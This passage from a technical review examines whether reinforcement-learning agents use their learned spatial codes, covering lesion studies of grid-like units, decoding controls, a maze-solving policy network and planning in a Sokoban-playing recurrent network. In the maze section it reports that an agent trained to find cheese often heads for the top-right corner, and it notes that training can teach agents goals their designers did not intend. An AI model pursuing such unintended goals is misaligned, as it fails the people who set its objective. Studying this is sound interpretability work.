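Banino and colleagues call the impact relatively mild and attribute this to the training. A network trained with incomplete goal codes can learn to tolerate missing units, whereas a laboratory animal gets no such training before its brain is damaged.

If so, the agent should have tolerated the random lesion especially well, because the lesion removed only slightly more of the code than training had. But its score after that lesion was 152.5, little more than half of the ordinary agent's 289. Either training with missing units did not make the agent very tolerant, or it had already made the agent a much worse navigator before any lesion.

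The missing figure is this agent's score with a complete goal code. The 289 cannot stand in for it, because it belongs to the agent trained in the ordinary way. Two invented values show how much depends on it:

| Score before the lesion, if it were | Loss from random lesion | Loss from grid-like lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 7.5 | 33.9 |
| 280 | 127.5 | 153.9 |

If the agent scored 160 before any units were silenced, silencing the grid-like units would do more than four times as much damage as silencing random ones. That would make the explanation plausible and the grid-like units look important. If it scored 280, both lesions would do severe damage, and the choice of units would hardly matter. We cannot tell from the published scores which starting score is closer to the truth.

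The explanation has another weakness. Training silenced a random fifth of the code's units, so the policy nearly always had most of the grid-like units available. The targeted lesion removed 64 units at once, probably including almost all the grid-like ones if this agent had as many as the ordinary one. Training had not prepared the agent to lose a whole type of unit. If the policy depended on grid-like units in particular, the two lesions should have very different effects. Alternatively, training may have taught the policy to draw on all kinds of units, in which case the irregular ones can do much of what the grid-like ones do.

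A floor effect could also have narrowed the gap. The agent trained without a goal code still scored 123.2 points, presumably by searching, and the agent with the grid-like lesion scored only about three points more, so its score may have had little room to fall further. This explanation would strengthen the case that the grid-like units matter, because it suggests that silencing them removed nearly all the benefit of the goal code, while the random lesion left some of it. But the two agents were trained differently, and a damaged code could mislead an agent into scoring lower than one that had learned to search without a code.

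The silenced units may also not have been very grid-like. Sorscher's group doubted that Banino's units were any more hexagonal than smoothed random noise. If that is right, the experiment compared two sets of irregular units, one with somewhat higher gridness scores, and a small difference between the effects of silencing each set would not be surprising.

The substitution therefore shows that the stored code as a whole determines where the agent goes, at least in an open arena. But the lesions are weak evidence that the hexagonal units are mainly responsible for this.

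A lesion chosen by scale would test the theory more directly. In the worked example, silencing the 47 cm module in both codes would make distances of 130 and −82 cm almost impossible to tell apart, so an agent that combined remainders should sometimes head straight in the wrong direction, toward a predictable place. An agent that used the layer as a general description of location would not be expected to make that mistake. Banino and colleagues selected units by gridness across all scales and reported average scores, which cannot reveal such errors. They said they could not release the agent's code, which relied on proprietary components, so others would have to rebuild the agent to look for these errors.

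## Lesions and untrained networks as controls

The lesions in Banino et al. had a weak effect, either because the hexagonal units contribute little or because other units can compensate for their loss. The same uncertainty affects most work on spatial codes, because a network can carry spatial information that never affects its output and can lose part of a code it uses without performing worse.

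### Information that a network carries but does not use

In most rooms the view changes from place to place, so a network that processes camera images will be active in different ways at different places, whatever its task. If it has thousands of units, a decoder can usually find a weighted sum of them that tracks the agent's position, and some units will respond mainly in one part of the room. These patterns can appear even if the network doesn't use them. Later layers receive activity only through their connections, so a pattern that those connections don't pass on has no effect on the output.

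Let *h* be the hidden activity, *Wh* the scores that a simple policy gives to its possible actions, and *Dh* the decoder's estimate of position. There can be a change *δ* in the activity for which

*Wδ* = 0 but *Dδ* ≠ 0

This change moves the decoded position but leaves every action score the same, so a policy can ignore position even when a decoder recovers it perfectly. Decoding and rate maps therefore cannot establish whether a network uses its spatial code, though this argument does not show that any particular network ignores it.

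One of several controls for interpreting a successful decoder is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same design but random weights, as researchers did for the blind agents' memories. Any spatial information in the untrained network comes from its inputs and design, not from learning. A trained agent may well still use such information. For example, a depth image shows where the nearest wall is without any learning. Comparison with an untrained network can therefore test claims about what training added, but it gives little evidence about which information the agent uses.

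Another control is to limit the decoder. A linear decoder that reads only a few units has much less capacity to construct a layout itself than a large neural network does. Researchers can also train the same decoder on shuffled labels, for example by giving each location the coordinates of another random location. If the decoder learns this scrambled map almost as well as the real one, its success reflects its capacity to memorise.

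When an agent moves continuously, its position and network activity both change slowly, so they can appear related by chance over a short recording. Shuffling individual time steps removes this slowness and makes chance performance look worse than it is. Shifting the whole record of positions by a random amount is fairer because it keeps the record smooth but breaks its link to the activity.

### Spatial units in networks that recognise objects

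In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for spatial units in three networks designed to identify objects in photographs rather than navigate. They tested each network with its trained weights and again with random weights. Two of the networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, scan an image with small filters, and the third, ViT-B/16, is a transformer adapted to images.

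The images came from a simulated laboratory, where an agent took 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart, at each of 289 points (17 × 17) in a small square area. The networks processed each picture separately, so they had no memory and no information about movement. Luo and colleagues then trained linear decoders to predict the agent's coordinates, its heading and its distance from the nearest edge of the area. Even when trained on only 30% of the points, the decoders worked well at the others, where memorising the training points would not have helped.

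All the networks, trained and untrained, did better than guessing at random or always choosing the middle of the range, though VGG-16 gave lower errors with its trained weights than with random ones. A network can only make the information about position already in a picture easier or harder for a linear decoder to read. Random filters preserve much of the similarity between neighbouring views, which helps explain why the untrained networks did better than guessing. A decoder trained directly on the pixels would have been a more demanding baseline than guesses that ignore the picture.

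Luo and colleagues next classified the units by criteria from neuroscience:

- A place unit had to have a field covering at least 10 pixels of its rate map and at most half the area.
- A direction unit had to be more active for some headings than others, by the same measure that Banino and colleagues had used.
- A border unit had to be sufficiently more active near one of the walls than in the centre.

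Many units in both early and late layers of VGG-16 met at least one criterion. Most of these met more than one, and a significant share were tuned to both place and direction. A unit tuned to both could be detecting a particular view, such as a corner seen from one side. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's test would exclude many of these units because it required a field to stay in the same place whichever way the agent faced.

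The team tested whether the spatial units mattered for decoding. They ranked the units by tuning strength, removed the top ones and trained a new decoder on the rest.

| Units removed | Effect on decoding |
|---|---|
| Those with the strongest place, direction or border tuning | Little change, even when a large share was gone |
| The same number chosen at random | Little change |
| Those with the largest weights in the original decoder | Clearly larger errors, though decoding was still possible |

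Luo and colleagues conclude that spatial cell types may arise inevitably in complex networks and be unnecessary for spatial cognition. Their results support the first claim for place, direction and border units, at least in a room with rich visual detail. They did not look for grid-like units, so the argument does not extend to them.

The second claim goes further than the experiment supports because of how Luo and colleagues did the removal. Suppose units A and B both equal the agent's distance along a corridor, and a decoder estimates that distance as ½A + ½B. If A is silenced and the decoder is unchanged, the estimate for an agent at 6 m drops to 3 m. A new decoder trained after the silencing learns to use B alone, and the error disappears. The error with the original decoder measures how much the readout relied on A, while retraining tests only whether the remaining units still carry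 the information. Luo and colleagues trained new decoders, so they showed that other units carried the same information. They could not show which units an agent would rely on, because their agent moved at random and had no policy.

One eLife reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* made a similar objection, arguing that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and does not measure spatial cognition. The reviewer said that to justify the claim, the team would need to silence the tuned units in a network that navigates and test how well it still navigates. In its own assessment, eLife called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

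The reviewers also pointed to properties of real spatial cells that a vision network would not reproduce. Many of these cells keep their tuning in the dark. When a landmark moves, head direction cells rotate their tuning together, including cells tuned to directions facing away from it. Independent detectors of visual features would not be expected to do this.

Luo and colleagues replied that the reviewers had misread their purpose. They were offering a null model, a baseline that any claim about special cell types should have to beat, and not a model of the brain. That is a good use for their networks, but as one reviewer noted, a null model proves nothing about a particular set of recordings until someone shows that the recordings look no better than the null. Likewise, a place-like unit in an artificial agent with a camera is weak evidence of learned mapping unless it is more sharply tuned,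 or more stable across headings and in darkness, than the units of an untrained vision network in the same room.

### Matching a lesion to its control

If unit *i* has activity *h*ᵢ and connects to unit *j* with weight *w*ⱼᵢ, silencing unit *i* removes *w*ⱼᵢ*h*ᵢ from unit *j*'s input. The damage therefore depends on how active the silenced units were and how strongly they were connected, as well as on what they represented. Two lesions of 100 units each are not comparable if one set was twice as active as the other.

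A well-matched control pairs each target unit with another that has similar average activity, and ideally similar outgoing weights, but different tuning. The rest of the network has to stay frozen, because further training could compensate for the missing units. Setting a unit to zero can push the network into a state that never occurred in training, so performance may fall for reasons unrelated to space. Fixing each unit at its average activity, as Dwivedi and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

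### Removing band-like and grid-like units

A lesion study much closer to what the reviewer asked for had appeared a year before the reviews. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed units from a network that tracks its own position. They used the recurrent network of Sorscher and colleagues, which has 4,096 units, takes velocity as input and is trained to match the activity of 512 simulated place cells. They trained it in three environments of the same shape and placed the place-field centres at new random positions in each, to imitate remapping in the hippocampus.

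They classified the units without deciding in advance which types to look for:

1. They discarded 954 units that were silent everywhere and 11 that were unusually active with weak spatial tuning, which left 3,131.
2. They rotated each unit's rate map through a full circle and recorded how well it matched the original at each of 360 angles.
3. An algorithm grouped units with similar matching patterns and produced 18 clusters.
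4. Three clusters contained units with band-shaped fields, running in directions about 60 degrees apart. The researchers merged these by hand into one group of 604 units.

They call this group toroidal, after the torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A band-like unit responds to the agent's position in one direction only, and its response repeats. If *k*₁ is the wavevector of its bands, its activity depends on the phase

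*φ*₁ = *k*₁ · *x* (mod 2π)

which goes round a circle as the agent crosses the bands. Bands in a second direction supply another phase, *φ*₂. If the three sets of bands have the same spacing, their wavevectors can be chosen to add up to zero, and the third phase is just −(*φ*₁ + *φ*₂). Two independent circles define a torus, so every location corresponds to a point on its surface. The arrangement also makes path integration simple. With bands 80 cm apart, a step of 20 cm straight across them always advances the phase by a quarter of a cycle, wherever the agent starts.

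For comparison, Schøyen and colleagues took the 604 units that looked most like grid cells, those with the highest gridness scores summed over the three environments. Only 56 of them were among the 604 units that formed the torus, fewer than the roughly 89 that two random groups of this size would share (604 × 604 / 4,096).

The team then silenced units ten at a time by setting all their incoming weights to zero, leaving the other weights unchanged, and measured the error in the network's reported position after 20 steps. Silencing grid-like units increased the error about as much as silencing random units, while silencing toroidal units increased it faster. The torus was still recognisable after 50 toroidal units were silenced, but after 200 it had broken up and the network had almost completely lost the ability to path integrate. Silencing 200 random units left the torus intact.

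Schøyen and colleagues' random control was too mild because it drew from all 4,096 units, including the 954 that were already silent. A random lesion of 200 units therefore removed only about 153 that had ever been active. This exaggerates the gap between the effects of lesioning toroidal and random units. Removing 200 grid-like units also did roughly the same damage as removing about 153 active ones, which suggests that grid-like units matter less than typical active units.

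Comparing toroidal units with grid-like units avoids this problem, because both groups were the same size and the units with high gridness scores were presumably all active. This comparison is the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. It is not fully controlled either, because the researchers did not match the groups for activity, and the toroidal units may have fired more strongly. But the torus broke up at the same stage as performance collapsed, which makes a difference in activity alone a less likely explanation.

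Path integration errors accumulate, so damage to the tracking mechanism should make the error grow with each step. When Schøyen and colleagues silenced 100 grid-like units, the error stayed almost constant. They suggest that these units instead help translate the network's internal position into place-cell activity, where damage would cause about the same error at every step.

The conclusion applies to a fairly special network. Schøyen and colleagues used the same settings as Sorscher's group, and they acknowledge that such patterns appear for only a small subset of possible settings. When they trained the network in ten environments, the spatial patterns became faint and they found no clear torus.

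### Redundant units and population codes

When a code is redundant, a lesion may do no harm even if the network uses the lesioned units. The model in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) tracks position entirely through a learned grid code, yet it could still path integrate when the researchers added random noise to the code or set some of its values to zero. Its accuracy also improved with the number of units in each module. Silencing a few units in such a model would have little effect, and someone relying on that result alone might wrongly conclude that the model did not use them.

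The same reply applies to the grid-like units in Schøyen's network. The lesions removed at most 360 of the 604 units, so at least 244 always remained. But the toroidal group was the same size, and losing a third of it was enough to disable the network. If the grid-like units do contribute to tracking position, their contribution must be much more redundant than that of the toroidal units. The grid-like group may also have been mixed, because the researchers chose its members by rank and set no minimum score.

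A code can also be spread over a population so that no type of unit is essential. Luo's results fit this description, and Schøyen and colleagues argue that ensembles of cells, not single cells, are the functional units. Lesions that target units by their tuning are then hard to interpret. If 1,000 units each carry a small part of the position signal, the 50 with the tidiest rate maps may be no more important than any other 50, even though the network depends on the signal as a whole. A null result from such a lesion is evidence against a special role for tidy units, but not against the use of a spatial code.

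The training sweeps produced networks that path integrate without grid-like units. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes another such network but concludes that the model does not rule out grid cells as a basis for path integration in the brain, since a task can have more than one solution.

Evidence from living brains points to a role for grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington cite mice with a genetic form of Alzheimer's disease, which have both disrupted grid cells and poor path integration. They also cite people at genetic risk of the disease, whose grid coding is disrupted long before other symptoms appear. But the disease affects much more than grid cells, so these cases don't isolate the effect of disrupting them. The receptor removal mentioned earlier is better evidence because it was more selective.

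The animal results and Schøyen's lesions may not conflict. In rodent recordings, the joint activity of a grid module forms a torus. In Schøyen's network, the band-like units formed the torus and the units with high gridness scores did not. If the torus is what tracks position, the band-like units are this network's counterpart to grid cells, and a hexagonal rate map is a poor guide to which units function like grid cells.

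Finally, decoding accuracy doesn't measure how well an agent performs. Luo reports the error of a decoder that the researchers trained afterwards. Schøyen reports the error of the network's own output, which is better, but that network only estimates its position and never chooses where to go. An agent that only needs to know which room it is in might take the same routes after a lesion that doubled its position error from 10 to 20 cm. In other cases, even a small error could make an agent miss a doorway.

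### Telling an unused code from a redundant one

A hypothetical agent has to walk 6 m down a corridor and then turn. The activations of units A, B and C each equal the distance it has walked in metres. The agent turns when the larger of A and B reaches 6, and its policy ignores C. So A and B are redundant with each other, and C is unused. All three have identical rate maps, and a decoder could read the distance from any of them.

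| Change to the units | Where the agent turns |
|---|---|
| None | 6 m |
| Silence A, B or C alone | 6 m |
| Silence B and C | 6 m |
| Silence A and B | Never |
| Add 2 m to C | 6 m |
| Add 2 m to A and B | 4 m |

Silencing A and B together can distinguish C from the others, which silencing one unit at a time cannot do. Shifting A and B together can also distinguish C, and it produces a specific error that general damage would not.

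In a real network, the copies of the position code are not labelled, so the experimenter has to find them. With the network frozen, they could train a decoder to read position, remove the pattern of activity it relies on, and train a new decoder on what is left, repeating this until a new decoder did no better than one trained on shuffled labels. At each stage they would test the agent and compare it with one that had lost an equal amount of activity unrelated to position. If the agent still performed normally after the last copy was removed, the code was unused in that task. If it performed normally for several rounds and then failed, the code was redundant.

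Position is often mixed up with other information, such as what the walls look like, so removing it completely could also damage the agent's vision. Shifting the code is therefore a useful second test. In Schøyen's network, an experimenter could set the grid-like units for a single step to the activity they would have 20 cm further on, and leave the toroidal units unchanged. If the network's position estimate jumped and then returned to normal, the grid-like units would contribute to the readout but not to the tracking. If the error persisted over later steps, they would be part of the tracking mechanism. If the estimate didn't change, the toroidal units might have compensated for the shift, and the experimenter would have to shift each group separately and both together before concluding that the grid-like units are unused.

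## Following a spatial code through to the choice of action

Showing that an agent uses its position code explains most of its decision in an empty corridor but much less in a building, because there an agent can represent its position and its goal perfectly and still walk into a dead end.

### A U-shaped wall

Suppose a U-shaped wall stands between an agent and its goal. The back of the U is 4 m long, and its two arms are each 3 m long and point south. The agent is inside the U, midway between the arms and 2 m from the back wall, facing north. The goal is 4 m due north of the agent.

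| Where the agent is | Straight-line distance to the goal | Shortest walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0 m | 8.1 m |
| Against the back wall | 2.0 m | 9.4 m |
| At the tip of either arm | 5.4 m | 5.8 m |

Following the straight line brings the agent closer to the goal but lengthens its remaining walk. To get out, the agent must first move away from the goal, to the south-east or south-west. The goal vector doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on the positions of the agent and the goal and would be the same without the wall.

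A full account of the agent's decision has to add four things:

- Which goal the agent pursues. Several places may be worth going to, and training may have taught the agent to seek something its designers did not intend.
- How obstacles alter the route. The network has to combine the goal with the layout of the walls, either before the agent sets off or after it has hit one.
- When to explore. If the agent has never been round either arm, it may have to find out which way gets through.
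- How the result becomes an action. Facing north, an agent that turns 10 degrees at a time, like the blind agents, would need about twelve right turns before its first step towards the tip of the eastern arm.

An agent could get out of the U by following the wall or wandering until it found the opening, so watching it escape would not settle these points. Banino and colleagues intervened more directly by substituting a goal code, but they did this in an open arena with no walls to go around. Other researchers have since made similar changes in agents that face walls, although those agents have very different networks.

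### Moving the goal inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that another group had trained by reward to find cheese in a maze. The agent sees the whole maze from above as a small image and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Its network processes the image through 15 convolutional layers, which scan it with small filters. Each decision depends only on the current image.

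During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Knowing the cheese's location is therefore not enough to predict which goal the agent will pursue.

Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese if it was near the top-right corner, if it was a short walk from the fork, and if it was close to the fork in a straight line. An efficient agent should ignore straight-line distance, because walls can make a nearby place a long walk away. The evidence that this agent used it is weak, because accuracy fell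 only to 81.7% without it, and its effect was zero or reversed in four of 13 related networks.

About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that were active mainly where the cheese was. To test these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from a different maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

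The difference between 40% and 11% suggests that the channels affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but the 11% shows that they also carry something else. In a second test, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the probabilities of the agent's actions over every open square of 30 mazes. The average was 1.26 percentage points when the cheese locations were unrelated and 0.88 when they matched. For 11 channels chosen at random, it was about 0.5 to 0.6 in both cases. They accept that this effect is weaker than they expected, though most squares in a maze of corridors offer little choice.

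They then edited channel 55 by hand, setting a single number to +5.5 at the position matching a chosen part of the maze. This changed only one number out of 32,768, but the agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. At other times it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure reliability, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. If the shortest path to the target has *t* steps, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the agent takes the correct action at step *i*, the score is

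(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

which is the typical probability of a correct step. In 13 × 13 mazes the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are not success rates. With a probability of 0.7 at each step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it could make a mistake and still arrive later.

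The agent was harder to redirect to targets farther from the path to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

Mini and colleagues also edited the network's activity using a "cheese vector", which they computed by subtracting its activity for a maze without cheese from its activity for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original location. It therefore seems to encode cheese at a particular place rather than a general desire for cheese.

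After a successful edit, the agent still followed the corridors to its new target. The edit changed the goal, and the rest of the network found the route there. The researchers did not trace how. Their mazes also contain no loops, so only one route connects any two squares. The agent has to avoid dead ends but never has to choose between a shorter and a longer route.

### Future moves decoded from each square

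Researchers have learned more about routes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In the version researchers usually use, the agent sees the whole board, which has four boxes, four targets and an open area of up to 8 × 8 squares.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that learns to play from reward alone. The version that later researchers studied most has three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times, called "ticks", before every move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. At every tick, the layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board.

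In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders on this memory. (Thomas Bush is not the Bush who worked out how grid cells could supply a goal vector.) For each square, one decoder predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also output "never". The correct outputs depend on what the agent later does, so the decoders read out future moves rather than the current layout.

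The decoders did far better than similar decoders given the picture of the board. For each square, the better decoders needed only the 32 numbers at that square, and adding those of its eight neighbours hardly helped. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

These plans improved with more computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour more closely as the ticks passed. In individual levels, the arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through an episode, the arrows changed to go round it. The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that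 the network can plan this way but not how often it does.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a similar improvement. Six extra steps of computation at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not have that time. The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing early mistakes that the agent cannot undo.

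The agent also gains time on its own by walking in circles without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. The decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at similar times in other episodes. Forcing the agent to wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that lost less reward by standing still than by moving, the agents replaced much of the circling with standing still. Together, these results are good evidence that circling gives the agent time to plan.

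### How often an edited plan changes the moves

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows these plans by editing them. To make the memory represent a certain direction at a square, they added the decoder's weights for that direction to the square's numbers:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

where *g* is the memory at the square and *w*ₖ holds the weights for answer *k*. They built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. In some levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in others they were for a box. The researchers marked squares on the short route as "never" and added one arrow at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

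| Layer edited | Agent's route: decoder's weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: decoder's weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights had about the same overall size, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the difference. The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the network computed the rest. The main limitation is that each set of 200 levels consisted of 25 designs, rotated and reflected, and every level offered a ready alternative.

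Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard difficult levels, changing one planned move at a time. Editing a box's planned direction changed the agent's moves as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures were sensible, because the new push would have got the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Editing the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% if success with any alternative direction counted.

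This last result seems to contradict Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90% for the agent's route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory as the 2024 study, suggests why. The network's plan for the agent's own path affects its moves only when the agent is not pushing a box. In Bush's test levels, the agent was walking to a different part of the board, while in ordinary play the plan for the boxes often decides the next move. Bush and colleagues also blocked the short route at every step, a stronger edit than changing one arrow.

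### From a plan to a move

The 2025 follow-up did most of its analysis without decoders. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network (32 in each of three layers) and found that many directly represent a direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They called 59 of the channels path channels. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced the share by 41.3%.

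They also traced how the plan becomes an action. The network copies the planned path of a box into channels for the agent's movement, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Four further channels, one for each direction, pick out the move planned at the agent's current square. Another four spread that move across the whole grid, where the final layers read it. Editing had the following effect at each stage, again counting a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions the researchers tried:

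| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Channels that pick out the next move | 98.9% |
| Channels that spread the next move across the grid | 99.7% |

The 86.3% is more informative than the last two figures because it comes from editing the plan itself. The channels behind the last two figures are so close to the output that changing them is almost the same as changing the action.

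### Backing out of a dead end

The follow-up also shows how obstacles alter the route. The connections between path channels extend a plan one square at a time, more strongly straight ahead than round a corner. In one large level, a path grew backwards from a target. At a junction it went straight on instead of taking the correct branch, turned at a wall and then ran into a second wall. The channel took a strongly negative value there, which spread back along the path to the junction and weakened the wrong branch. The correct branch then grew until it reached the box.

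To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the wall positive. The network then kept the wrong branch, and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated the edit at similar moments in 512 levels. In the channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, it prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases. In the channels for nearer moves, it did so in 48.9% of cases, perhaps because negative values there have other uses, such as suppressing competing directions.

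This is the best evidence so far of how a trained agent can deal with something like the U-shaped wall. The network does not need to walk into the dead end to reject it, because it detects the wall while planning, before it moves. Altering one part of the mechanism also caused a specific mistake, not just worse performance.

Another edit tested how the network chooses between two open routes. The researchers gave it a starting memory containing two partly drawn plans for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When three squares were missing from the longer plan and two from the shorter one, it chose the shorter route. It therefore seems to favour whichever path connects first. When the network starts with no plan in memory, the shortest path usually connects first, so the agent can appear to compare lengths even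 though it does not.

These results also bear on whether the network searches, meaning it generates several plans and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues think its behaviour resembles a search from both ends. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively doubted that it searches, because they found no sign that it assigns a value to each plan. Their 2025 results are closer to Bush's view. The network can represent competing paths at the same time, and the path with stronger activity suppresses the others, so activity works somewhat like a value, though it does not measure path length.

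The mechanism failed on a 40 × 40 board, much larger than those in training, where the activity faded after 10 to 15 squares and the plan never connected. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 allowed the network to solve the level. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks they had trained from different random weights, but all had the same architecture. They cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, so the choice of goal is only partly understood even in this well-studied case.

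### Applying the method to LSTM navigators

The maze and Sokoban networks are easier to edit than the LSTM navigators because their activations are arranged in grids aligned with the board, so the researchers knew roughly which activations belonged to which square. The Sokoban channels are often shifted by a square or two, which the researchers corrected for. These networks also apply the same weights everywhere, so a pattern that means "box right" at one square means the same at the next. An ordinary LSTM stores its activations in a single list with no spatial order. To move a remembered wall one metre east, an experimenter would first have to find out how the network represents a wall at each location, if it represents walls separately at all.

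The aligned grids also make the spatial codes less surprising. Unlike the blind agents, these agents see the entire layout from above at every step, so a channel that is active at the cheese may largely be passing on what is in the picture. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrent memory, but its network is convolutional too.

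Much of the method would carry over. Researchers could train decoders on an LSTM navigator's memory to predict where it will go next from each part of a building, and compare them with decoders that receive only its past path and its goal. They could then edit the decoded route and check whether the agent takes the new route, including parts that the researchers did not specify. Random edits of the same size would serve as a control.

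Replacing activity, as Mini and colleagues did, might work even if we don't know how the LSTM represents walls. Suppose a blind agent explores two versions of a building along nearly the same path, and only one version has a door in the back wall of the U. The experimenter then puts the agent inside the closed U with its memory from the version with the door. If the agent uses a remembered layout, it should walk to where the door was. As a control, a memory from another journey in the closed version should not send it there. Wijmans and colleagues came close to this test when they transplanted whole memories, but they did not change the remembered layout and predict a wrong turn from it.

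Researchers do not appear to have tried either experiment on an LSTM navigator. They also have no comparable account of when an agent decides to explore. The cheese mazes and Sokoban boards are fully visible, so there is nothing to discover. The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues switch from exploring to returning to food, but the evidence that memory guides this switch comes from behaviour and decoding, not from editing the agents' memory.
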